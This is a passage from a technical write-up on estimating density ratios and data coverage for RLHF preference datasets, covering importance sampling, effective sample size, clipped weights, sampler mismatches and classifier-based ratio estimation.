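UltraFeedback is also an intermediate case, because a developer can run some of its 17 models but not others. If one model wrote a fraction a of the responses, then mu(y|x) is at least a times that model's probability for y. Dividing pi(y|x) by this lower bound gives an upper bound on the density ratio. If the 17 models were used equally often, KL from the whole pool exceeds KL from any one model by at most ln 17, or 2.8 nats, and the mean ratio is at most 17 times as large. To use this bound, the developer has to reproduce the instructions the model was given for UltraFeedback,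 since those also changed its probabilities.

### When the policy of interest is the unknown optimum

Many guarantees compare the trained policy with the best possible one, so they depend on how well the data cover a policy nobody has. Steier notes that this coverage coefficient cannot be calculated exactly, so one must use approximate diagnostics. Coverage of a specific candidate is much easier to estimate, because the developer can sample from the candidate and look up its probabilities.

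KL regularization provides some indirect information about the optimum. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, show that if a policy scores nearly as well as the optimum on the regularized objective, data sampled from it must cover the optimum reasonably well. Let pi* be the optimum, and let the shortfall be its score on that objective minus the score of the policy pi that would supply the data. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and pi stays within a factor of exp(R/beta) of pi_ref, then

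mean ratio of pi* to pi ≤ 1 + K × shortfall/beta,

where K = (M − 1)² / (M − 1 − ln M) and M = exp(2R/beta).

The argument has three steps:

1. Since pi* is proportional to pi_ref × exp(r/beta), the shortfall equals beta × KL(pi || pi*).
2. Both policies are within a factor of exp(R/beta) of pi_ref, so pi* makes no response more than M times as likely as pi does.
3. For any ratio z up to M, (z − 1)² is at most K × (z − 1 − ln z). Averaged over responses from pi, the left side becomes the mean ratio minus 1, and the right side becomes K × KL(pi || pi*).

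Without regularization, the connection disappears. Huang, Li and colleagues give an example with one best response and several that are slightly worse. A policy that always gives one of the worse responses loses almost no reward, but it never produces the best response, so the mean ratio is infinite.

The bound is useful only when regularization is strong. With R = 1, beta = 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, the mean ratio is at most 1.09. Lowering beta to 0.1 raises that limit to about 49 million. The shortfall is also unknown, because it depends on the optimum's score. One can still rank possible data sources by their regularized scores and prefer the highest, but this ranks the bounds, and the order of actual coverage may differ. If the scores come from a reward model, they also contain the errors that made coverage a concern.

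Win rates avoid that last problem because they come directly from human comparisons. Huang, Li and colleagues derive a lower bound on the mean ratio from how often a policy beats a strong comparator. If the comparator is optimal and the policy wins 1% of the time, the mean ratio is at least 2.7. At 10% the bound is only 1.2, and above 25% it is no better than 1, which adds no information because every policy has a mean ratio of at least 1. A very low win rate is therefore a reason to reject a data source, but a higher one is weak evidence that the source covers the optimum.

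### Why a sample cannot bound the maximum ratio

Developers cannot determine the maximum density ratio in practice, even when they know both models' probabilities. If a developer draws 1,000 responses from the candidate and calculates each density ratio exactly, the largest is a lower bound on the maximum. A response that the candidate writes once in 10,000 attempts is absent from 90% of such samples, and the ratios of the sampled responses put no upper limit on its ratio. Searching for texts with high ratios can raise the lower bound, but no search can check all 10^1500 possible texts.

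The mean ratio has the same weakness to a lesser degree. If the rare response has a ratio of 10^12, it adds 10^8 to the mean ratio but only 0.003 nats to KL, and most samples of 1,000 responses don't include it.

The coverage profile is the easiest coefficient to estimate when the probabilities are known. Each response either reaches the threshold N or doesn't, so the share that reaches it can be estimated as in an opinion poll. A sample of 1,000 independent responses gives this share to within about 3 percentage points. If none of the 1,000 reaches the threshold, the true share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, however large the ratios of the unsampled responses may be.

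### Finite coefficients and the exp(KL) rule

A language model's output layer, a softmax, gives every token a positive probability, so the coefficients are finite, but they can be too large to be useful. Suppose the inputs to the data source's softmax differ by at most 20 at each step, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least 2 × 10^−14. For 300 tokens, this guarantees only that the density ratio is below about 10^4,110. Some samplers discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, in which case the ratio can be infinite.

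It is more practical to ask how many responses from the data source are needed to learn about the candidate. Importance sampling weights each response in the dataset by its density ratio, w(x,y). To estimate the candidate's average reward, for instance, one averages w(x,y) × r(x,y) over the dataset. The estimate is correct on average, but most of its value may come from a few rare responses with enormous weights.

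*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(KL), which is about 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20. This rule holds when the log-ratio is close to its average for most of the candidate's responses. When t is large enough, the error is small with exp(KL + t) samples, but with exp(KL − t) samples even the simplest estimate, the average weight, is likely to miss its true value of 1. For these results to apply, t has to exceed the log-ratio's typical spread.

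A sample of size exp(KL) only reaches the threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that one term in Chatterjee and Diaconis's error bound falls with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make the bound tight, and the actual error may fall faster.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when importance sampling becomes accurate over a series of increasingly hard problems with growing samples. It does so if and only if w/n tends to zero for nearly all responses drawn from the candidate, where n is the sample size. This condition concerns the coverage profile, because it requires the share of the candidate's responses with ratios comparable to n, or larger, to tend to zero. When the log-ratio varies widely, the profile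 is therefore a better guide than KL to the necessary sample size.

### Why a small variance proves little

People often judge an importance-sampling estimate by its variance, which they calculate from the same weighted sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis criticise this practice with an example that amounts to 100 coin tosses, where the coin is fair under the data source but lands heads 70% of the time under the candidate. The KL is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is around 3,700 samples, give or take a factor of about 50 because of the spread in the log-ratio. The mean ratio, which determines the true variance of the average weight, is 2.8 million, so relying on that variance would lead to a far larger sample than necessary.

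The *estimated* variance errs in the opposite direction. The fair coin's most common result, 50 heads, has a density ratio of 0.00016. A small sample consists mainly of results with ratios well below 1, so their average is too low and the estimated variance can also be small. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the variance test will probably have passed, whatever the two distributions are. At a tolerance of 0.1, their upper bound on that size is about 10^303, which is larger than any real sample, so the coin example is the more practical warning.

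An even simpler failure occurs when the sample misses something entirely. Suppose 5% of the candidate's responses cite invented court cases, while the data source produces such responses with probability 0.00001. The two distributions are otherwise proportional. The density ratio is 5,000 for responses with invented citations and 0.95 for everything else. The mean ratio is 251, but KL is only 0.38 nats, so two samples should be enough under the exp(KL) rule. The rule fails here because the log-ratio is not concentrated around its average.

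A dataset of 10,000 responses has a probability of 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.90, of containing no invented citations. In that case, every weight in the sample is 0.95 and the estimated variance of the average weight is zero. The effective sample size, which is meant to show how many fresh candidate responses would be as informative as the weighted data, would be 10,000. If the reward model overrates invented citations by 1 point and is right about everything else, the weighted estimate of its average error under the candidate is zero, but the true average is 0.05.

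Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different diagnostic, the largest weight as a share of their total, averaged over repeated samples. A large share means that one response dominates the estimate. In the coin example, this diagnostic detected the lack of convergence in small samples. They acknowledge that it can fail. Their counterexample has the same structure as the invented citations, with one outcome that the sampler rarely produces making up about half of the target distribution. When a sample doesn't contain that outcome, neither this diagnostic nor any other calculation on the sample's weights can reveal it.

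### Sampling from the candidate instead

If 5% of the candidate's responses contain invented citations, a sample of 200 would include about ten of them, and the chance that it includes none is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,000. Sampling from the candidate is therefore a good way to find gaps in coverage, because it produces such responses often enough for a small sample to include them. Generating the responses also costs little compared with labelling them.

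If the developer can calculate the data source's probabilities, the same 200 responses are enough for a rough estimate of the mean ratio, typically within about 80 of the true value of 251. That is accurate enough to clearly show that coverage is poor, whereas most datasets of 10,000 responses would have shown no sign of the problem.

Without those probabilities, the developer can still read the candidate's responses, notice the invented citations, and count how many responses contain them in a second batch and in the dataset. Counting in the first batch would bias the result, because the developer used that batch to choose what to count. Suppose 10 of 200 responses in the second batch contain invented citations and none of the 10,000 in the dataset do. With 90% confidence, the candidate is at least 90 times as likely as the data source to invent a citation, so at least one response with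 an invented citation must have a density ratio of 90 or more. The same counts imply a mean ratio of at least 3.4. Both bounds are correct but far below the true values of 5,000 and 251, because 10,000 responses are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.0001 from one of 0.00001.

Sampling from the candidate can also miss rare kinds of response. A kind that the candidate produces once in 1,000 attempts is absent from 82% of samples of 200 responses. Missing it has little effect on the estimated average error if the reward model's mistakes on it are of ordinary size. But if the reward model overrates such responses, training may make them much more common, so a measurement on one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

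The table covers the main cases. "Known" means the developer can calculate mu(y|x) for any response, and "mixed" means they can do so for some of the models that generated the data.

| Data source | Policy of interest | What the case permits | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Named candidate | Estimate | KL and the coverage profile; the mean ratio if rare responses do not dominate it; only a lower bound on the maximum ratio |
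| Mixed | Named candidate | One-sided bound | Upper bounds on KL, the mean ratio and the profile, from a known model and its share of the data |
| Unknown | Named candidate | One-sided bound, otherwise proxy | Lower bounds from counting kinds of response, with at most ln n nats for KL; proxies such as embedding distance for the rest |
| Known | Unknown optimum | One-sided bound | If the source is pi_ref and rewards span a range of R, the maximum ratio is at most exp(R/beta) |
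| Mixed | Unknown optimum | One-sided bound or proxy | If pi_ref wrote a share a of the data, the maximum ratio is at most exp(R/beta)/a; otherwise only proxies |
| Unknown | Unknown optimum | Proxy only | Win rates against a strong policy, or scores on the regularized objective |

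## Computing density ratios when the sampling model is known

A developer who can still run the model that generated the dataset's responses can calculate the density ratio of any response. This takes one scoring pass through that model, one through the candidate model, and no human labels. Averaging the ratios is harder because the ratio of a long response is the product of hundreds of token ratios, so a few responses can outweigh all the others.

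### From token probabilities to coverage

The measurement has five steps:

1. Choose a random sample of prompts and have the candidate write one response to each.
2. Run every prompt and response through both the candidate and the data source, and record the log-probability that each model gives to each token. Include the token that ends the response, because otherwise the ratio misses differences in where the two models stop.
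3. Add up the log-probabilities under each model. The log-ratio, log w, is the candidate's total minus the data source's total.
4. Summarize the log-ratios. Their mean estimates KL, and their quantiles show how widely they vary. The share that is at least log N estimates the coverage profile at N. The average of w itself estimates the mean ratio.
5. Put an interval around the mean ratio with the bootstrap: draw a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, and recalculate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

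A sample that estimates KL well can badly underestimate the mean density ratio. If the log-ratios of the candidate's responses are normally distributed with a mean of 10 nats, their variance must be 20, because density ratios average 1 over the data source's responses. A sample of 1,000 responses from the candidate estimates KL to within about 0.3 nats. The true mean ratio is exp(20), or 485 million, and half of it comes from responses with log-ratios above 30. The candidate generates such a response about four times in a million, so the sample almost certainly contains none, and the estimated mean ratio is typically several times too low. The bootstrap interval is also too low, because it only resamples the same 1,000 responses. If a handful of responses supply most of the estimated mean ratio, the coverage profile is safer to report.

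### Effective sample size

The developer can also calculate w for the responses already in the dataset. Weighted by w, the dataset imitates a sample from the candidate, and the effective sample size is the number of fresh candidate responses it is worth:

ESS = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

ESS is n when all n weights are equal and close to 1 when one response has nearly all the weight. In a large dataset, the average of w is close to 1 and the average of w² is close to the mean ratio, so ESS is roughly n divided by the mean ratio.

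For a preference pair with independently drawn responses, the weight is the product of the two density ratios, so the mean ratio for the pair is the square of the mean ratio for one response. With these pair weights, the two candidates from the four-response example compare as follows.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1.44 | 27.3 |
| ESS of 10,000 single responses | 6,900 | 370 |
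| ESS of 10,000 independent pairs | 4,800 | 13 |

The 13 is an expected value, and the ESS calculated from an actual dataset can be higher. For B, the most heavily weighted pair contains response 4 twice and has a weight of 2,500. Only one pair in 10,000 is like this, so 37% of datasets with 10,000 pairs contain none, and their calculated ESS is about 46. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) also points out that multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves ESS unchanged. ESS therefore measures how unequal the weights are, and it can reach its maximum even when they are all too small.

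Two checks can reveal a misleading ESS. The first is whether the average weight is close to 1, as it should be. A lower value suggests that the dataset lacks part of what the candidate writes. In the datasets with no pair that contains response 4 twice, the average pair weight is about 0.75, because such pairs make up a quarter of B's pairs. The second check is to compare n/ESS with the mean ratio estimated from the candidate's own responses. If the candidate's responses give a much higher figure, the dataset probably contains too few high-weight responses.

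ESS is also an approximation. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it gives the precision of a weighted average only under mild conditions, such as a weak correlation between the weights and the quantity being averaged. Reward error may well violate that condition, since a reward model tends to make its largest mistakes on responses that are rare in its training data, which are the ones with large weights.

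### How length defeats the calculation

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives that, if the token ratios are independent, the mean ratio of a response is the product of the mean ratios of its tokens. A mean ratio of 1.01 per token corresponds to a KL of only about 0.005 nats, but over 500 tokens it gives 1.01^500, or about 145. At that ratio, 10,000 single responses have an effective sample size of about 69, and 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of less than one.

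If the mean ratio is 1.05 per token, it is about 4 × 10^10 for 500 tokens, so even a dataset of a billion responses would be worth less than one fresh response. The ESS formula can't return a value below 1, so the developer would see an ESS slightly above 1 and one response with nearly all the weight. KL would still be measurable. If the log-ratios are roughly normal, it would be about 12 nats, and the exp(KL) rule would put the threshold for importance sampling near 200,000 responses.

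Real token ratios depend on each other, but Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a response's log-ratio still grew with the square root of the number of tokens, as it would if the token log-ratios were independent. They measured this at three points while training Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. However, they were comparing a policy with a recent copy of itself. A candidate that has picked up a new style may differ from the data source in the same direction at many tokens, and the standard deviation would then grow faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

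ESS can collapse even when sequences are short. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records to evaluate a language model that recommends treatment for sepsis. Every four hours, the model chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The test set had 500 patients with about ten decisions each. Multiplying the ratios over each patient's stay gave an ESS of 1.9 out of 500 for the full system and 2.1 for the untrained language model underlying it. For the full system, one patient had two thirds of the total weight.

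A small neural network trained to imitate the clinicians did little better, with an ESS of 2.46. Only 0.19% of its ratios at individual decisions were extreme enough to be capped, so the low ESS came mainly from many small differences multiplied together. Some of those differences were deliberate, because the network sampled its choices at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the more likely options.

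Unlike the sampling probabilities for text, the probabilities with which clinicians choose sepsis treatments are unknown, so Pei and colleagues had to fit a model of them. Errors in that model also reduce ESS. They capped each decision's ratio between 1/20 and 20, which affected 47% of the full system's ratios. Their main estimate puts the system ahead of the clinicians by 0.214 on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival. It combines predictions from a fitted outcome model with a weighted correction that relies on about two patients' worth of records.

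At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with the estimated clinician policy, heavily enough to keep ESS at 10 or more in validation groups of about 57 patients. The system's advantage was 0.058, with an interval that included zero. The patients and the available treatments also differed, so the blending can't explain the whole change. Blending raises ESS, but the evaluation then concerns a policy closer to the clinicians' own.

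### What clipped and averaged ratios measure

Researchers who train language models on older samples face the same extremely large ratios, and they usually replace w with something less extreme. According to *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), weighting each response by a function f(w) of its density ratio alone makes the weighted data represent a policy proportional to mu(y|x) × f(w). That policy is the candidate when f(w) = w, but other weights generally measure coverage of a different policy.

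Clipping sets every ratio above a ceiling c to c. The weighted data then represent a policy proportional to the smaller of pi and c × mu. With a ceiling of 10, response 4 makes up 17% of this policy's output instead of 50% of candidate B's, and the ESS of 10,000 responses rises from 370 to about 1,080. The data cover candidate B no better than before, because the higher ESS is for a policy that gives the badly covered response less often.

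Clipped ratios retain some information about the candidate. Their average over the candidate's responses is a lower bound on the mean ratio. For B, this average is 7.3, while the mean ratio is 27.3. A modest sample estimates the clipped average well because clipping limits how much any single response can contribute. The average of the clipped ratios over the data source's responses falls short of 1 by at most Cov_c and at least half of Cov_2c, so the shortfall gives a rough estimate of the coverage profile. For B, the shortfall is 0.4, and Cov_10 and Cov_20 are both 0.5.

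Shen and colleagues prefer a smooth function that shrinks large ratios towards zero. One of their settings is w² × exp(3(1 − w)), where w is the ratio, which gives a response with a ratio of 50 a weight below 10^−60. Training with this kind of weight remained stable even with 64 successive updates on one batch of responses. It is a poor choice for measuring coverage because it removes the responses that the data cover badly.

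Flattening raises w to a power eta between 0 and 1. The weighted data represent a policy proportional to mu^(1−eta) × pi^eta, which lies between the data source and the candidate. With eta at 0.5, the ESS for B is about 3,150, but response 4 makes up only 13% of the intermediate policy's output. The average flattened weight over a large dataset gives a lower bound on KL of −ln(average)/(1 − eta). For B this bound is 1.16 nats, about half the true value of 2.35.

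Length normalization takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is the same as flattening with eta equal to 1 divided by the number of tokens. If every token ratio is 1.1, the normalized ratio is 1.1 at any length, but the full ratio for 300 tokens is 2.6 trillion. Shen and colleagues show that the policy this weight describes approaches the data source as responses get longer, so long responses will seem well covered for almost any candidate. The average *logarithm* of the normalized ratio over the candidate's responses is still useful because it estimates KL per token.

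Per-token ratios avoid the product. Fakoor and colleagues calculate ESS over all the tokens in a batch, so response length alone doesn't reduce it. With a mean ratio of 1.05 per token, the ESS is 95% of the number of tokens, whether responses have 5 tokens or 5,000. This ESS measures how closely the two models agree on the next token after text that the data source wrote. The candidate may soon produce text that the data source never would, and these ratios don't measure agreement there. Shen and colleagues add that per-token weights do not correspond to any single policy, because tokens in the same response get different weights.

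The cumulative ratio at position t is the product of the token ratios up to that point. Zhang and colleagues prove that it corrects exactly for anything that depends only on the first t tokens, and that it varies less than the full ratio. It therefore measures how well the dataset covers the openings of the candidate's responses. In a dataset of 10,000 responses with a mean ratio of 1.01 per token, ESS stays above 100 for about the first 460 tokens. At 1.05, it drops below 100 after about 94 tokens. A developer can plot ESS against t to see how far into a response the dataset remains informative, but people usually judge whole responses, so good coverage of the openings is only partly reassuring.

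| Weight | Policy that the weighted data imitate | What it can still estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | The candidate | KL, the coverage profile and the mean ratio |
| Ratio clipped at c | The candidate with fewer badly covered responses | A lower bound on the mean ratio, and roughly the coverage profile near c |
| Ratio to the power eta | A policy between the data source and the candidate | A lower bound on KL |
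| Length-normalized ratio | For long responses, nearly the data source | KL per token, from its average logarithm |
| Per-token ratio | No single policy | Disagreement about the next token on the data source's own text |
| Cumulative ratio up to token t | The candidate, for the first t tokens | All the coefficients, for openings of t tokens |

### Reweighting pairs to correct a reward model

Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, the method of Ackermann and colleagues, uses density ratios to repair a reward model. After a stretch of PPO, it refits the reward model on the original preference pairs and multiplies each pair's loss by

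w = [ pi(y_w|x) × pi(y_l|x) ] / [ mu(y_w|x) × mu(y_l|x) ],

where pi is the current policy. The weight doesn't contain the probability that a person prefers y_w, because that probability is the same whichever model wrote the responses, and it cancels. The weighted loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on new pairs from the current policy, without any new labels.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the refitted model's loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

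4 × W × R_n + W × L × sqrt( 2 ln(2/delta) / n ).

Here W is the largest pair weight, L is the largest possible loss on one pair, and n is the number of pairs. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise. The bound grows in proportion to W, the square of the maximum ratio. With 10,000 pairs, L = 1 and delta = 0.05, the second term is 0.14 for candidate A, whose W is about 5, and 68 for candidate B, whose W is 2,500. The bound is useless for B because no loss can exceed 1.

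In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues modified the weights heavily to control this variance. They divided the current policy's probability by a mixture of 90% original policy and 10% current policy, which caps the ratio at 10, and they raised the ratio to the power 0.001 to flatten it. Even without the cap, that exponent would turn a ratio of a trillion into a weight of 1.03. A pair would lose a fifth of its weight only if it were about 10^100 times less likely under the current policy. For two summaries of 40 tokens each, that means each token would have to be about 18 times less likely on average. Most weights were therefore probably close to 1.

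The method nevertheless did well when a larger reward model again compared its responses with reference responses. On TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model won 73.6% of comparisons after two refits and 62.9% with ordinary PPO, averaged over three runs. The win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and from 64.9% to 79.8% for the largest Pythia model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Gains were smaller on shortened chatbot conversations from AlpacaFarm, where the small Pythia model went from 21.3% to 24.5% and Qwen from 66.1% to 69.5%. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final judgments on the summarization task, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

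It is less clear that density ratios produced these gains. The main ablations changed the reference point of the KL penalty or reset PPO's value network, and neither involved refitting the reward model on unweighted pairs. Exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no sign that stronger weighting helped. Each figure came from one run. The toy problem used the full weights, but its responses were not sequences, so the weights were not products of per-token ratios.

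### Effective sample size during training

Many systems for reinforcement learning generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so the responses come from a copy that is several updates old. Both copies' probabilities are available, so ESS can be used to measure how much the delay matters. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) used ESS in *PipelineRL* to check their own system, which sends new weights to the generating model while it is still writing. The oldest tokens came from policies further behind than in any conventional setup they tested, but ESS was about the same as in a conventional setup with eight updates per batch, so the number of updates alone is a poor measure of mismatch.

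*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang and colleagues) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, using responses ten updates old. It clipped the whole-response ratios at 8 for training but calculated ESS from the unclipped ones. ESS fell first, then KL between the two copies jumped and accuracy dropped sharply. The same sequence occurred in a smaller model trained on school mathematics. The paper's remedy shrinks updates as ESS falls, in proportion to its square root, and adds a baseline that lowers their variance. With this remedy, training took about 30% less computing time than training on fresh responses, and the model scored 71.6% on a 500-problem test, compared with 72.0%.

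Fakoor and colleagues use per-token ESS to limit the weight of each token. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 16-bit precision while a copy at 8-bit precision generated the responses. With GRPO, a standard method, the average reward peaked at 0.54 and then fell below 0.1, but with the ESS-based limit it stayed above 0.49 until the run ended. In another experiment, which used responses sampled at a temperature of 0.6, both methods collapsed. Each result comes from a single run.

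All these studies use ESS to judge whether an update is reliable, and none of them tests whether it predicts errors in a reward model. Whole-response ESS can collapse when the sampler is only ten updates behind, so it will probably be close to its minimum of 1 for a preference dataset whose responses came from a different model a year earlier.

### Mistakes that produce wrong ratios

The probabilities have to match how each model sampled. Most samplers divide the model's raw token scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature favours likely tokens. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.7, these become 0.958 and 0.042. If the dataset comes from the model at 0.7 and the candidate is the same model at 1, the mean ratio after 100 such choices is about 3,800. Ignoring temperature would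 give a ratio of exactly 1 for every response. Fakoor and colleagues acknowledge that, in their temperature experiments, their software recorded log-probabilities before applying the temperature, so neither the ratios nor ESS reflected the change.

Top-p sampling causes a more serious error. At each step it keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. If the data source used top-p sampling, any response containing a discarded token has zero probability under mu, so its true density ratio is infinite, but computing the ratio from the model's ordinary probabilities gives a finite value. If each of the candidate's tokens has a 0.1% chance of being one that the data source would have discarded, 26% of the candidate's 300-token responses have infinite ratios, and this share rises to 95% if the chance is 1%.

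KL and the mean ratio are then infinite too, and the useful figure is the share of candidate responses that the data source could not have generated. To calculate it, the developer needs the data source's full token probabilities at each step. For the remaining responses, they must divide each token's probability by the total probability of all tokens that top-p kept at that step. The dataset contains no discarded tokens, so its ESS can be high even when many candidate responses are not covered. Its average weight will tend towards the share of candidate responses that the data source could have generated.

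Chat models take input in a particular template, with markers for each speaker and often a system prompt that gives general instructions. The developer should score each response with the template and system prompt used to generate it. The wrong template usually lowers the probability that the data source assigns to its own responses, which makes the ratios too high. Leaving out hidden instructions, like those in UltraFeedback, has the same effect.

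Two models with different tokenizers split the same text into different tokens, so token-by-token ratios have no meaning. The developer has to compare whole responses instead, tokenizing the text for each model and summing that model's token log-probabilities. The result is still approximate, because a model can often produce the same text through several token sequences, and scoring only the standard one understates the text's probability.

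Finally, the same weights can give different probabilities in different software. Developers often generate text with a fast inference program and calculate log-probabilities with a training program, and the two may differ in numerical precision or in how they carry out the arithmetic. If the discrepancy were random with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats per token, it would reduce ESS over 500 tokens to about 29% of the sample, even if the candidate and the data source were the same model. With a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, ESS would be about 95% of the sample. A developer can measure this error by generating responses from one model, scoring them in both programs and computing the ratios as if the scores came from different policies. Any ratio other than 1 is measurement error, and real differences in coverage have to be larger than this error to be detectable.

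## Estimating density ratios when the sampling model is unknown

Some preference datasets contain responses written by people, or by models that the dataset doesn't name or that nobody can run any more. The developer then has samples from the data source but cannot calculate mu(y|x), one of the two probabilities in the density ratio. Steier recommends estimating density ratios before using a fixed dataset to improve a policy, and not deploying the result if coverage is poor. If similar texts have similar density ratios, the developer can estimate the ratio by training either a classifier to distinguish the candidate's responses from the dataset's or a language model to imitate the data source.

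### Training a classifier

The classifier method needs only samples from both sides:

1. Have the candidate answer the dataset's own prompts. Label its responses 1, and label the dataset's responses, both preferred and rejected, 0.
2. Train a classifier to output c(x,y), the probability that the candidate wrote response y to prompt x.
3. Convert that probability to a density ratio.

The third step follows from Bayes' rule. If there are n_pi candidate responses and n_mu dataset responses, the odds from an ideal classifier are

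c/(1 − c) = [ n_pi × pi(y|x) ] / [ n_mu × mu(y|x) ],

which gives

w(x,y) = (n_mu/n_pi) × c/(1 − c).

Suppose there are 10,000 dataset responses and 2,000 candidate responses, and the classifier gives a response a 90% chance of being the candidate's. The odds are 9, and multiplying by 5 to correct for the class sizes gives a density ratio of 45. The prompt probabilities cancel because both classes contain the prompts in the same proportions. If the candidate had answered users' prompts instead, the odds would also reflect the difference between the two sets of prompts.

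The classifier has to be calibrated, so that 90% of the responses it scores at 0.9 came from the candidate policy. If the classes are equal in size and its log-odds are 20% too large, a true ratio of 1,000 is estimated as about 4,000.

A nearly perfect classifier gives useless ratios. In the earlier example, where the candidate's log-ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 10 nats, the best possible classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but half of the candidate's responses have ratios above 22,000. A dataset of 10,000 responses has only a 4% chance of containing even one response with a ratio that high, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether such a ratio is 10^5 or 10^10. The training loss also barely depends on the difference, because once the odds on a candidate response reach a million to one, its loss is 0.000001, and higher odds can lower it by at most that amount.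 The reported ratio then depends mostly on when training stopped and how strong the regularization was.

The classifier's decisions are still useful in that case. Suppose that on new data it attributes 90% of the candidate's responses and 1% of the dataset's responses to the candidate. The developer can treat the responses attributed to the candidate as a category to count, like the invented citations earlier. At least one response in this category must have a ratio of 90 or more, the mean ratio must be at least 81, and KL must be at least 3.8 nats. Apart from sampling error, these bounds hold even if the classifier is badly calibrated.

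### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Telescoping replaces one hard comparison with several easier ones. The developer chooses distributions p_1 to p_K that lead gradually from the candidate to the data source, trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the results:

pi/mu = (pi/p_1) × (p_1/p_2) × … × (p_K/mu).

If the log-ratios are normal and the KL is 50 nats, a single classifier can have an error rate as low as three in ten million. With ten evenly spaced steps, each step has a KL of 0.5 nats. The best classifier for a step is right 69% of the time, so both classes have plenty of examples wherever it has to estimate a ratio.

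Suitable intermediate distributions are harder to find for text. The simplest idea is to mix some of the candidate's responses into the dataset, but this can still leave a very large ratio to estimate. If 1% of the mixture comes from the candidate, the ratio of the candidate to the mixture is at most 100. The ratio of the mixture to the data source is 0.99 + 0.01 × w, where w is the ratio of the candidate to the data source, so it is still enormous wherever w is enormous.

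A better option is to splice responses. The developer keeps the first t tokens of a dataset response and has the candidate write the rest. Splices at t and t + 10 differ only in whether the source or the candidate wrote the ten tokens between them. If the KL divergence between the candidate and the source is 0.1 nats per token, it adds up to 30 nats over a 300-token response but only 1 nat over each ten-token block. Thirty classifiers, one per block, or a single classifier that also receives the position, cover the whole response.

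Splicing requires more extrapolation in later blocks, because each classifier learns from openings that the data source wrote, while the developer needs ratios for the candidate's responses, whose openings the source may never produce. Errors also add up across blocks, so if each of the 30 classifiers understates its log-ratio by 0.1 nats, the final ratio is too low by a factor of about 20. Telescoping adds no dataset responses, so it cannot certify a KL above the ln n limit.

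### Memorization, formatting and length

A classifier should only score responses it was not trained on, because it can memorize its training examples. Suppose the candidate and the data source are the same model, so every true ratio is 1 and the true KL is 0. A large classifier could still learn to label each training example correctly with 99% confidence. The candidate's responses in the training set would then appear to have ratios of 99, and the estimated KL would be 4.6 nats.

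Cross-fitting prevents this. The developer divides the prompts into, say, five groups, trains on four of them, scores the responses in the fifth, and repeats until every response has a score. The developer has to divide the data by prompt because datasets such as UltraFeedback have several responses to each prompt.

Cross-fitting alone does not correct overconfidence. If the same classifier is confidently right on half of the new responses and confidently wrong on the other half, the estimated KL is close to zero, as it should be, but the estimated mean ratio is about 50. The average ratio over the dataset's responses is also about 50 when it should be 1, so checking this average would reveal the error. The usual fix is to rescale the log-odds using training prompts set aside for this purpose.

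The classifier may also separate the two sources by formatting or length. If the candidate uses bulleted lists in 95% of its answers and the dataset's human writers use them in 0.1% of theirs, the presence of a list alone implies a ratio of about 950. That ratio is correct, but it is a poor guide to reward error if the reward model handles lists well. Other cues are artifacts of processing, which arise, for example, when the dataset's compilers remove trailing spaces or cut every response at 512 tokens.

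To find out how much length and formatting matter, the developer can train one classifier on length alone and another on text without its formatting. If accuracy falls from 99% to 60% without formatting, then formatting accounted for most of the separation. Removing information cannot raise the true KL or mean ratio, so any large gap that remains is a real difference in content. The original figure is still worth reporting because reward models often misjudge length and style.

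### Fitting a stand-in sampler

The other method is to train a language model on the dataset's responses, preferred and rejected alike, and use its probabilities, mu_hat(y|x), in place of mu(y|x). The rest of the calculation is the same as for a known sampler. The estimated KL is then

KL + average of log( mu(y|x)/mu_hat(y|x) ) over the candidate's responses.

The second term is the bias, which depends on how accurate the stand-in is on the candidate's responses. Training makes the stand-in accurate on responses from the data source, but the source may rarely produce the candidate's responses.

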